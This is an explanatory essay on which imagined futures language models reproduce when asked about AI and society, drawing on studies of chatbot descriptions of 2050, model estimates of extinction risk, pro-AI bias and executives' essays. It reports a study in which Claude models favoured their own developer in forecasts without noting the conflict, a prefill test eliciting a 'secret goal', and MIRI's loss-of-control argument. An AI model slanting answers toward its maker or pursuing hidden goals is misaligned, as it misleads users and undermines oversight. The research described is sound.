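# Whose imagined futures do language models reproduce when asked about AI and society?

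## What does it mean for a model to reproduce someone's future?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. When someone asks a chatbot how artificial intelligence (AI) will change society, it describes a world that does not exist yet. That description may draw mainly on English-language writing about technology, most of it from the United States and Britain, and may leave out the futures that people in China, India, Africa or Latin America have imagined for themselves. Critics often say that models "reproduce" a Western outlook. *Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026) makes this claim based on answers from four chatbots. "Reproduce" covers several different claims, and good evidence for one can be no evidence for another.

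### One prompt and the choices in its answer

In *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050*, a master's thesis from the University of Turku in Finland, Lantta (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek a simple prompt, "Describe a probable future in 2050", and two close variants. Lantta collected 108 answers, all on one day in January 2025. The models are now old, but the thesis prints three of the answers in full, which few studies do.

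In one answer to a prompt that did not mention AI, ChatGPT described a future in which AI does most labour-intensive work by 2050, along with much of the writing, music and art. In this future, a few technology corporations dominate the world economy while many people live on a basic income from the state. Those who can pay live to 120 or longer, and blocs under "AI-superpowers" fight a new cold war.

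Anyone who describes a future has to decide who acts in it, and in this answer the actors are corporations, superpowers and "humanity". Progress means longer lives, fusion power, stronger materials and bases in space. The fears are inequality, cyberattacks, a ruined climate and loneliness in virtual worlds. Billions of climate refugees appear, mostly as a strain on the cities they reach, and people attached to tradition appear only as "traditionalists" who resist human enhancement. The only named places are Earth, the Moon and Mars, and there is no mention of any country, language or religion. None of this is exactly a mistake, but a different author could have put a farmers' cooperative or a health ministry at the centre and counted reliable harvests as progress.

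The same choices are present in short answers but are harder to see. LADbible's *ChatGPT had worrying response when asked what the world will look like* quotes three sentences from ChatGPT about the world in 50 years. Cities become denser and greener and AI becomes part of everyday life, but ChatGPT doesn't mention who builds the cities or installs the AI. In the last sentence, it says the future depends on "who controls" technology, without naming anyone.

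### Where a default answer comes from

Neither prompt named a country, a culture or a point of view. A model's response to such a prompt is its default answer, which comes from two stages of training.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a document, such as a book, a news article or a forum thread. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the resulting model to an author who can write many characters. (All three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.) A model at this stage has no single view of 2050, and it will continue a sermon about the future differently from a company's press release.

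Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, making helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues theorize that this refines a character the model assembles from its pretraining text without changing the character's basic nature, though they are unsure how complete the theory is. If it is roughly right, a default answer about 2050 depends on both the pretraining text and the character developers trained the model to play, which they only partly control. Anthropic writes of the Assistant's identity that "even those of us shaping it don't fully know".

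A default answer is a tendency rather than a fixed text because models choose their words partly at random, but the variation can be small. Lantta first planned to restart the chatbots before each repetition of a prompt, but dropped the plan because the answers were too similar. Instead, Lantta asked once and then requested "another" future three times in the same conversation. So only 27 of the 108 answers are first replies, and the collection is probably more varied than what people get when they ask only once.

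### Images of the future and sociotechnical imaginaries

Futures researchers call a single description of this kind an image of the future. The phrase comes from the Dutch sociologist Fred Polak, whose book on the subject appeared in 1955 and in English in 1961. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Polak, Fred*, he argued that hopeful images of the future preceded and helped guide the great transformations of Western society, from classical Greece to parliamentary democracy. Later writers use the term for any expectation about the future, whether held by one person or a whole community. Lantta places a chatbot's answer somewhere between the two, because it draws on the writing of very many people, but each answer is a one-off, like the view of a fictional individual.

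Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study science and technology as social institutions, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in 2009 to describe how nations tie their scientific projects to an idea of nationhood. In 2015, Jasanoff broadened the definition to include companies, professions and social movements. She defined these imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which rest on a shared understanding of the social order that science and technology can bring about and support.

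The same technology can therefore belong to different imaginaries. In *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 articles that use the concept, Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne retell the case of three countries that imported the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's innovation model. Britain treated it as a local cluster around Cambridge that would restore national leadership, Portugal as a nationwide network for catching up with richer countries, and Singapore as a set of global alliances that would help a city-state overcome the limits of its size. Each version involves a particular "we" with a particular problem, and a story about "humanity" leaves both out.

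By these definitions, a chatbot's answer is an image of the future rather than an imaginary, because no community has adopted it as its own. It can still contain parts of an imaginary. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) reads two 2024 essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic as performances of a corporate imaginary, and argues that the same claims from an anonymous blogger would carry no such weight. It is hard to say whether a chatbot's answer carries that weight, because it has no author with any standing, but a large company supplies it and many people read some version of it.

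### Forecasts and visions

Futures researchers also ask whether an author presents an image of the future as possible, probable or preferable. A possible future is one that might happen. A probable future is one the author thinks likely, usually because of present trends, and a preferable future is one that ought to happen. A future's likelihood does not determine whether it is preferable. Utrecht University's *Around the future in eighty worlds* points out that people can attach a value judgement to any future, however far-fetched, and that the boundaries between categories change over time, since a Moon landing was once a preposterous idea.

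Lantta's three prompts differed only in this one word. Lantta looked for six themes connected with religion or with things people hold sacred in a secular way, and counted how many of the 36 answers to each prompt contained each theme.

| Theme | Possible | Probable | Preferable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical or moderate use of technology | 26 | 31 | 30 |
| Human enhancement, very long lives, space settlement | 25 | 24 | 18 |
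| Human connection, purpose, personal growth | 21 | 18 | 30 |
| Mindfulness and whole-person health | 14 | 11 | 23 |
| Harmony with nature | 11 | 5 | 22 |
| Traditional culture and religion | 9 | 12 | 17 |

Harmony with nature goes from 5 answers to 22 when the wording of the question changes from "probable" to "preferable", while human enhancement becomes less common. The smaller differences are less reliable because the answers came in groups of four from the same conversation and so are not independent. Lantta also found more variety within each type of future than between the types. Even so, using only one of the three words would have given a different picture of which futures these models tend to produce.

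Comparisons between models and human traditions can mix up probable and desirable futures. The word "will" makes "How will AI change society by 2050?" a question about a probable future, whereas a sociotechnical imaginary is by definition a desirable one. If a researcher compares a model's answer to that question with a government's statement of its hopes, part of the difference will come from the wording of the question.

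If ChatGPT forecasts that AI will do most labour-intensive work by 2050, a reader in 2050 can check whether it was right. DeepSeek gave Lantta a vision of a preferable future, in which machines take over routine tasks and people turn to art, music and storytelling. People can share that vision or argue against it, but no event could refute it. A one-sided forecast, drawn entirely from the writers of one region, might still turn out accurate, but accuracy can't justify a vision that only some people would choose.

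The forecasts are also hard to check before 2050, but researchers can already test whether a model's probabilities are consistent. *OptimismBench* (2026) does this with 60 pairs of opposite outcomes, such as passing and not passing an exam. The probabilities of an outcome and its opposite must add up to 100%, so a model that gives 70% to passing and 45% to not passing is off by 15 points. A steady tilt towards the good outcomes is a bias that researchers can detect without knowing what really happened. The same method would work for "AI widens inequality by 2050" and its negation, though it could only expose a slant, not show which forecast is true.

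In practice the two kinds of statement overlap. Amara and Salancik, in *Forecasting*, argue that futures work differs from scientific prediction in purpose, not rigour, because a scientist wants to test a model of the world and a futures researcher wants one good enough to make decisions with. Forecasts can also help bring about what they describe. *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context* (2026) lists investment, regulation and institutional priorities among the ways this happens. Some sentences are also phrased as forecasts but express a vision. Barkett, for example, interprets the statement by OpenAI's Sam Altman that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now" as a moral justification for whoever is building that future. A model's default answer about what "will" happen can pass on hopes in the same way.

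### Resemblance, omission and causation

The claim that a model reproduces a certain future may mean that its answers resemble a body of writing, that they omit other writing, or that a body of writing caused them.

Resemblance is the form of reproduction that is easiest to show and easiest to overrate. Showing it takes a sample of the model's answers, a sample of the writing they may resemble, a measure of closeness, and at least one other body of writing for comparison. Without that comparison, the finding is nearly meaningless, because longer lives and competition between great powers could appear in a Chinese policy paper as easily as in a Californian essay. It also helps to know how varied people's images of the future are. Lantta notes that they are not necessarily more diverse than the models', and that religion is scarce in them too. A developer's nationality is not a reliable guide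 to what its model will resemble. DeepSeek's futures were very similar to those of its American rivals and included no Chinese medical or spiritual practice by name.

A claim that a model omits something needs a baseline, because a 500-word answer leaves out nearly everything. The researcher has to say what a reader could fairly expect to find, then show that it is repeatedly missing. In a good example from Lantta's thesis, the word "religion" occurs three times in 108 descriptions of the whole world's future, although a large part of the world is religious. The thesis's comparison between chatbots is weaker. Traditional culture or religion appears in 22 of ChatGPT's 36 answers and only 1 of Gemini's, but Gemini's answers were also much shorter, which may explain some of the gap.

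The published record used as a baseline can itself be lopsided. For *A Qualitative Study on Cultural Hegemony and the Impacts of AI*, Brown, Larasati and colleagues searched for in-depth studies of how AI researchers and developers see the technology's effects. They found 27, mostly from North America and Europe. A second search, aimed at underrepresented countries, found 4 more. Anyone who measures a model's omissions against the published record will miss anything the record also leaves out.

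A model that leaves a tradition out of its default answer may still describe it quite well once a user names it. The omission also does not show why the model left the tradition out. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that more diverse media exist from the places that models describe in clichés, and leaves open whether the models never trained on those media or trained on them and learned little.

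If training text caused a model's answer, different text would have led to a different answer. Lantta says that the Western, secular slant is "most likely" due to training data. That is a reasonable guess, but Lantta does not test it, and many other studies of bias also infer cause from resemblance.

The direct way to test whether a text influenced a model is to train the model twice, with and without that text. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this with small models for points of grammar and for simple facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They trained one model on everything and another without the sentences that carried the fact, then looked for cases where only the model trained on everything preferred the right statement to the wrong ones. Repeating this for every text behind a large model is impractical, so researchers use influence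 functions, which estimate how much a model's prediction would shift if one training text counted slightly less. Sindlinger and colleagues checked three versions of these estimates against their own controlled data. The texts that scored as influential were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the grammar or the fact at issue. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method gives the answer they want.

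The two-model test is harder to apply to an outlook on the future than to knowledge of a capital city. It works only if particular texts carry the property and a researcher can filter them out of the corpus. Optimism about technology probably meets neither condition, because it is spread across advertisements, news reports and novels. An easier experiment adds text to the training data instead of removing it. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) reports that training on passages about animal welfare changed how models reasoned about the subject, and that moralising passages had a larger effect than concrete descriptions of the same scenes. Such a result shows that a kind of text can shift a model, but not whether that kind of text produced the model's original slant.

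Sometimes an answer contains a detail unusual enough to suggest where it came from. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which researchers started Claude's reply with words about hiding a "secret goal", and the model continued with making paperclips. A machine that turns the world into paperclips is a familiar example in writing about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training would reward that particular goal. Tracing the answer to that writing is still an inference from resemblance, but a strong one, because the detail has so few other possible sources. Resemblance is weaker evidence for the origin of optimism and secularism, which have many possible sources. Training an assistant to be agreeable and to avoid giving offence might produce both, whatever the model had read about the future.

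## What do models say when asked about the long-term effects of AI?

Models' answers depend heavily on the question. When a researcher asks for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently take away its power, most models give a figure near 10% and usually name loss of control over AI as the cause. When simply asked to describe the future, models mostly write about a hopeful one and hardly mention that danger. The evidence on the probability estimates dates from November 2026 and covers hundreds of models, while the evidence on the descriptions is older and much more limited.

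### A question about extinction

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers a question taken word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The models were asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. They were also asked to give a range they were 90% confident in, pick the most likely cause from a list of four, and explain their answers briefly. Kauk ran the survey in one day through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, and repeated every query five times.

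| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' median is twice the researchers' median, but their mean is lower because some researchers gave very high figures. The two groups differ much more in spread, with the models' answers far closer together. This is partly because Kauk averaged each model's five answers, which hides variation. But the reliability figures in the paper imply that single answers would still have a standard deviation of only about 6 points, a quarter of the researchers'. The models are also less independent of one another than 1,321 people are, with about seven from each developer on average. Someone who asked several chatbots the question would probably conclude that experts broadly agree on the risk,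 although Kauk points out that no such consensus exists.

Newer models agree more closely with each other. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones, although the average hardly changed. The newer models also expressed more uncertainty, giving higher upper limits for their 90% ranges. Raising the reasoning setting from medium to maximum similarly increased the upper limit by 2.7 points but barely changed the estimate itself.

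Price made more of a difference. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the cheap end of the market to 13.2% at the expensive end. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so Kauk considers whether AI systems' answers are starting to reflect some information about their own capabilities, instead of only repeating what people have written. The results are consistent with that idea but don't establish it. Newer models may agree because they share more training data, including published estimates of this risk, or because developers train them in similar ways. The models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. One way to test this would be to keep published estimates out of a model's training data and see whether its estimate is still 10%.

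Chinese developers' models gave slightly higher figures, though one might expect lower ones if this fear came from America. The odds ratio was 1.25, which would turn an estimate of 10% into about 12%. This is weak evidence for a real difference, because a joint test for any effect of the developer's region fell just short of the usual significance threshold (P = 0.069). It is better evidence against the idea that Chinese models give distinctly Chinese answers about AI risk, at least in English. Kauk used only English, and the same models might answer differently in Chinese.

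### Loss of control as the cause

In 88% of answers, the models chose "rogue AI", meaning loss of control over AI, as the most likely cause. In another 10%, they chose an AI race, in which competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems. They chose failures inside organisations in 1% of answers and almost never chose malicious use. The result was similar across regions, and 221 of the 241 models chose rogue AI in most of their runs.

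The question encourages what looks like a very strong preference for one story about AI. If AI permanently disempowers the whole human species, people have lost control of AI almost by definition. A terrorist attack or a laboratory accident would have to be extraordinarily bad to have the same result. Kauk also compares only the probabilities with human answers, not the causes, so there is no human figure to compare with the 88%.

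The fixed list of four causes also limits the survey. Kauk took it from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2023 paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, and the models could not add to it. None of the four quite fits the view that AI will disempower most people by concentrating wealth in a few countries, while every system works as its owners intended. The survey shows which of the four causes models prefer when they have to choose one, but not whether they would have named any of them without the list.

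### Futures in which AI goes well

Lantta's 108 descriptions of 2050 come closer to what models say unprompted, because the prompts mentioned neither AI nor risk. But they are less direct evidence, because Lantta was studying religion and AI is only one subject among many. All three chatbots ran on models released in 2024.

The most common of Lantta's six themes, the ethical or moderate use of technology, appeared in 87 of the 108 answers. Lantta found that most of these mentions were brief asides in texts full of enthusiasm for technology. In one of DeepSeek's preferable futures, strict ethical rules govern AI and ensure that it serves humanity, so people have already solved the problem that dominates Kauk's survey. Very few answers mentioned superintelligent or conscious AI, which surprised Lantta because the same models readily predicted colonies on Mars and a worldwide network that lets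 people talk to trees.

The answers treat religion similarly. Three of them use the word or a related one. In one, spirituality adapts to scientific insights, another celebrates a plurality of traditions, and in the third, virtual reality helps people understand other religions. None of them describes a religious community that wants something from the future or objects to it.

According to Lantta, the vast majority of the answers were very hopeful, some excessively so, though this is an overall impression rather than one of the six coded themes. In studies of young adults in Finland and the United States, people were often hopeful about their own lives but pessimistic about the world, whereas the chatbots were hopeful about the world. Most of the dark scenarios, including ChatGPT's world of corporate rule and a new cold war, came when the chatbots were asked for "probable" futures. Even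 these probable futures relied heavily on technology to solve problems, and environmental activism almost never appeared in the answers. Lantta worries that readers who took such forecasts as fact might stop working on climate change.

No newer study appears to code models' open-ended descriptions of the future in this way, so it is unclear whether descriptions from late-2026 models are equally cheerful.

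*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) had copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, discuss the future of generative AI. In a Delphi study, an organiser sends questions to a panel of experts, summarises their anonymous answers, and sends new questions based on them, usually for several rounds. Here, copies of the model replaced both the organiser and the experts, and each "expert" received a randomly chosen nationality, education and field of work. The study consisted of twelve runs of five rounds each, with panels of different sizes.

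Rivalry between countries and the need for collaboration came up in all twelve runs, and economic inequality in eleven. Culture came up in four and environmental sustainability in three. The panels predicted "digital iron curtains" and proposed "AI embassies" to settle disputes. In one run, poorer countries fell further behind because they relied on open-source models that performed worse than commercial ones. Like this one, many of the harms the panels described came from AI spreading too little, as if more AI were bound to help. They mentioned other risks only in passing and never discussed human extinction or conscious machines.

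This is partly because the researchers deliberately made the questions constructive and forward-looking. It is harder to tell what effect the invented nationalities had. All the experts on a panel were the same model with different instructions, and *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* concedes that biases from pretraining may survive this kind of role-play. Real panels from Lagos and San Francisco might also disagree sharply about inequality between countries, which came up throughout these discussions, but a panel made up of one model is a poor way to find out whether they would.

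### A preference for AI in advice and estimates

It is hard to judge whether a description of 2050 is too hopeful, because nobody knows what 2050 will be like. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) looked at narrower questions, some of which have answers on record. They ran three experiments on the same 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, three Chinese models and one from the French company Mistral.

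In the first experiment, the researchers asked models for top-five lists of investments, subjects to study, careers, and companies to start. None of the 100 prompts mentioned AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. Nearly every list of subjects or companies included it, compared with 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists. The researchers call this prominence, not bias, because there is no correct number of times to recommend AI. All the prompts asked for the best or most promising options at the moment, and other research suggests such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

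The second experiment used US government records for 2,004 jobs. The researchers matched AI jobs with other jobs in the same occupation, industry, state and year, and asked the models to estimate the salaries. On average, the estimates were 11.0% too high for the AI jobs and 3.5% too high for the others. The researchers then swapped the job titles in 495 matched pairs and kept every other detail the same. An AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%, although the recorded pay for the AI jobs was only 2.7% higher.

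The title swap shows that the title itself causes the higher estimate, but it is less certain that the estimate is a mistake. The records contain the "prevailing wage", an official going rate for a type of work in an area, rather than what the employer pays. That rate depends mostly on the job's occupation, place and level. The researchers had matched the jobs on occupation, state and level, so the recorded wages could hardly differ much within a pair. If employers do pay well above the going rate for jobs with AI in the title, some of the apparent bias is knowledge of the market.

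The third experiment avoids this problem. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a US college programme had awarded in a given year, based on details such as the size of the institution and the previous year's total. They overestimated AI programmes by 28% more than similar computing programmes (95% confidence interval: 13% to 46%). The gap remained when the researchers compared AI with computer science alone, so a general bias towards computing can't explain it. However, many of the programmes were tiny. The true number was zero in 209 of the 608 cases, so the researchers had to add one to every figure to calculate ratios. For programmes of that size, a gap of 28% may amount to a few degrees.

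All 11 models leaned towards AI in both the salary and the degree estimates. As with the extinction question, Chinese developers' models did not differ clearly from American ones. Because the prompts were in English and the records were American, the experiments provide little evidence of how the same models would judge an AI career in Nairobi or Chengdu. They also concern the present, not the long term. Still, they make it less likely that the optimism in Lantta's descriptions is only stylistic, since the models' numerical estimates lean in a similar direction. Trabelsi and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey by Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa, who found that models expressed more positive attitudes than people towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches humans at most kinds of thinking.

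### Hope and fear in the same models

A 10% chance of catastrophe is compatible with a hopeful description of 2050, because it leaves a 90% chance of something else. People often hold both attitudes at once. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of the British public, 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. On a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), the same respondents averaged 57, with a wide spread.

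Strangely, the fear rarely appears in the models' answers unless someone asks about it. A difference in the models tested seems unlikely to explain this, because Kauk's sample included models released as early as 2023, and their estimates were not systematically lower than those of newer ones. Lantta's models may well have given a figure near 10% if asked.

A better explanation may be that a model asked to describe a probable future tends to write a typical one, and an outcome with a 10% probability isn't typical. The model could leave that outcome out of every description and still estimate its probability at 10%. This explanation works less well for Lantta's 36 "possible" futures, which don't have to be likely. A model that gives disaster a 10% chance might be expected to describe one occasionally. Even here the comparison is inexact, because Lantta's futures stop at 2050 and Kauk's question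 has no deadline.

For the same reason, neither result represents what models say about AI in general. Kauk asks how likely a specific terrible outcome is, but doesn't ask a matching question about a good one. A fairer comparison would include a question in the same format about a good outcome, such as AI ending extreme poverty, and an open request to describe the future, both put to the same models. If every model also gave nearly the same figure for the good outcome, the uniformity would have little to do with fear.

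Much smaller changes in wording can also shift a forecast about AI. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for the chance that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years. The imaginary user mentioned an AI company as a possible investment, and the researchers changed only the company's name. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their own developer, than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini gave slightly less favourable forecasts when the user named Google.

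A second test gave a similar result, which can't be explained by Claude taking the question to be about that particular investment. The user shared a tweet arguing that language models are not the road to AGI, and asked how likely it was that any company would get there with them. The tweet ended by tagging an AI company, which should have made no difference. Two recent Claude models still gave higher chances when the tag was Anthropic's, and their reasoning mostly did not mention a conflict of interest. Betley and colleagues interpret this as the model's own values leaking into its answers. Some of the slant in a model's answers about the future may therefore reflect a single company rather than a region or a language.

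The mixture of hope and fear may still have a common source. Lantta notes that humans also hold conflicting ideas about the future, and gives the example of AI executives, who describe the amazing things their technology will do while warning about its dangers. A model trained on their speeches and essays could produce either the optimism or the warnings, depending on what the user asked for.

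## What does English-language writing about AI's future contain?

English-language writing about AI's future includes executives' promises of wonders and warnings of disaster. It also includes calls for governments to stop the most advanced AI, calls for them to leave it alone, and arguments that talk of the distant future distracts from harm that AI does today. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) divide the debate about AI's risks among existential risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars, and analyse one manifesto-style text from each group.

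### Extinction, acceleration and present harm

For existential risk, they chose *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which they call the largest and most established organisation in that group. MIRI predicts that companies will build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that it will pursue goals nobody intended. People might then die as a side effect, because keeping them alive is "unlikely to be the most efficient solution" to whatever problem the AI is working on. Whoever controls such a system may gain enormous power for a while, but MIRI expects everyone to lose eventually. It calls for an international agreement to halt or strictly limit development, with a global "off switch". Part of this argument comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in the 1960s that a machine able to improve itself could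 set off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later popularised the idea as the singularity.

Accelerationists expect powerful AI to make people richer and freer. The American investor Marc Andreessen writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "everything good is downstream of growth", and that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely. He trusts markets to spread the gains. He fears stagnation, so he opposes regulation. He dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists".

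Critical AI scholars write about surveillance, racial bias and exploited workers. Oldenburg and Papyshev's example is the research philosophy that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published in 2022. DAIR wants the people a technology affects to help choose and carry out the research, to be paid for it, and to be free to refuse a harmful system even if engineers could build it. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that saying an AI "decided" something draws attention away from the company or public authority that bought the system and set its purpose. Some of Rehak's technical claims are out of date, such as the claim that language models are narrow tools for a single domain, but this argument doesn't depend on them.

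Oldenburg and Papyshev analyze one text per group, which is limited evidence about a whole debate, and they call their analysis a snapshot. They also leave out novels, films and news reports. Their most surprising claim is that all three groups treat the future as predetermined. This fits Andreessen fairly well, since he allows only one route to prosperity. It fits MIRI and DAIR poorly, because both warn of what will happen unless people intervene, which assumes that people can still change the future.

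### What AI executives write

The executives' essays don't fit neatly into any of the three groups. Barkett compares *The Intelligence Age*, by OpenAI's Sam Altman, with *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. The two essays appeared within weeks of each other in autumn 2024. Altman's is about 1,000 words and very confident, while Amodei's is about ten times as long and full of qualifications.

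Barkett finds the same four moves in both essays. Both writers distance themselves from hype and then make enormous predictions. Amodei, for instance, complains about AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts cures for most mental illness and a doubling of the human lifespan. Both also present general AI as the next step in human history, concede risks without changing their hopeful conclusion, and make their companies' work seem necessary while hardly mentioning competitors, investors or revenue. Barkett argues that rivals have good reason to sound different, so the similarity probably reflects the position both companies are in. Two essays can't establish this, and Barkett accepts that imitation may explain some of the similarity.

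Barkett also makes Amodei sound more certain than he is. Amodei calls a world in which democracies keep the upper hand an "eternal 1991", and Barkett reads this as a projection of liberal democracy's permanent triumph. But Amodei describes it as an optimistic outcome of one possible strategy. Shortly before, he writes that such a triumph "is not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and that he sees no strong reason to think AI favours democracy. These qualifications narrow his prediction, although Barkett says Amodei's opening disclaimers do not.

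*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025), a larger study, finds more disagreement. It analyses 14 texts that seven technology executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that expressed or questioned faith in technology's power to solve social problems. Each text's score is the weighted number of trusting sentences per 1,000 words minus the weighted number of questioning ones. Pérez-Urbina chose the weights and treats the scores as a rough guide, so small differences between texts mean little.

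The large differences are still informative. *The Intelligence Age* has one of the highest scores for faith in technology. Pérez-Urbina classes *Machines of Loving Grace* as milder optimism because Amodei also proposes non-technological remedies and denies that progress is automatic. Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy score as strongly critical. Barkett and Pérez-Urbina therefore disagree about how alike the two 2024 essays are, perhaps because Barkett compares the structure of the arguments while Pérez-Urbina counts sentences.

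In ten of the 14 texts, the author both promises a near-utopian future and treats technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 13, the author acknowledges a risk and then presents it as manageable, justifies it or explains it away. The exception is Andreessen's manifesto, which acknowledges no risks. This second pattern is less informative than it looks, because most people who raise a problem in an essay also propose an answer. Five of the seven authors became more enthusiastic over time. In 2020, for example, Google's Sundar Pichai wrote about why AI needed regulation, but by 2025 he stressed that policy should avoid "stymying innovation".

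Amodei published a long warning, *The Adolescence of Technology*, 15 months after *Machines of Loving Grace* (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*).

Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, argues that hopes and fears like these belong to one story, in which AI will bring either an apocalypse or something close to salvation, and in both cases matters more than anything else. In 2023, Altman called the transition to superintelligence "perhaps the most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". Bareis studied how chatbots became a sensation, using company websites, articles in The New York Times and statements by 17 prominent figures. All 17 are men, and many are very rich, run large companies or fund one another's projects. However, Bareis found them by following who refers to whom, which partly explains why they look like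 a closed circle.

### Six features to look for

Several of these ideas are specific enough for a researcher to look for them in a text.

Some English-language writing about AI's future treats general AI as a threshold after which everything changes. Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. His predictions cover the five to ten years after it arrives. Lockwood, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, quotes a later passage in which Amodei says AI may be one or two years from building its own successor. Altman's estimate of when the threshold will come has changed. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024) reports that in September 2024 he thought superintelligence was possibly still years away. In June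 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", and a 2026 Fortune article is headlined *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Superintelligence, takeoff and singularity are not quite the same event, but each is treated as a threshold.

Some of this writing makes AI seem inevitable by describing technology that arrives without anyone choosing it. Amodei writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)" and attributes this to market forces. In his 2026 essay, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he makes a conditional prediction that a careless reader could easily remember as unconditional. He says that continued exponential progress is "not certain", but that if it does continue, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI surpasses humans at essentially everything.

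Many of these authors also treat humanity as a single actor, usually by writing "we". In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wants AI to pursue "what we collectively really want". A few lines later, "we" means the AI industry, which is "building a brain for the world". Barkett observes that the 2024 essays present people in poor countries as beneficiaries of this future, not as people who shape it. Amodei says that governments in those countries must be free to decide whether to adopt AI's economic advice. But when he suggests who could write a better version of his essay, he lists experts in biology, economics and international relations, and doesn't mention people from those countries.

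The existential risk group mainly fears that humans will lose control of AI. MIRI writes that superintelligence "will be able to destroy us" and that its creators will not be able to stop it once it surpasses them.

The clearest example of abundance through growth is Altman's prediction that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He writes that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but the world will get rich so quickly that new policies become affordable. Amodei describes a similar "dream scenario" in which the economies of developing countries grow by 20% a year and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, with a stable population, an income of $2,000 per person would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so catching up would take about ten years, the slower end of his range. In this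 scenario, progress means Africa becoming as rich as China, regardless of what else Africans might want from AI.

The critical scholars add a focus on present harm and the right to refuse. A text has this feature if it says who is suffering now, who is responsible, and that people may decide not to build something. DAIR wants technology to follow "community needs, not … market demands". Amodei also discusses refusal, but he calls it an "opt-out problem" and compares it to the anti-vaccine movement. He rejects coercion but worries that people who refuse AI will become an underclass, and he hopes that better scientific understanding will change their minds.

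### How the models' answers compare

No study appears to have coded models' answers for these six features, but Kauk's survey about extinction and Lantta's collection of futures for 2050 allow a rough comparison.

| Feature | In the models' answers |
|---|---|
| General AI as a threshold | Rare in descriptions of 2050 |
| Inevitability | Visible in the published examples, where AI spreads and nobody decides to adopt it |
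| Humanity as a single actor | Partial: "humanity" acts alongside unnamed corporations and superpowers |
| Loss of control | The usual choice when models must pick a cause of extinction, but hardly present otherwise |
| Abundance through growth | Strong on technology, health and automated work, less clear on economic growth itself |
| Present harm and the right to refuse | Inequality is common, refusal almost absent |

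The open-ended descriptions are closest to the executives' essays. DeepSeek's future with strict ethical rules and Altman's plan in *The Gentle Singularity* both put safety first. In Altman's plan, people solve the problem of making AI do what they want, then make superintelligence cheap and available to everyone. The "traditionalists" in ChatGPT's future resemble the people in Amodei's opt-out problem. Both texts present refusal as something other people do, and give those people no future of their own.

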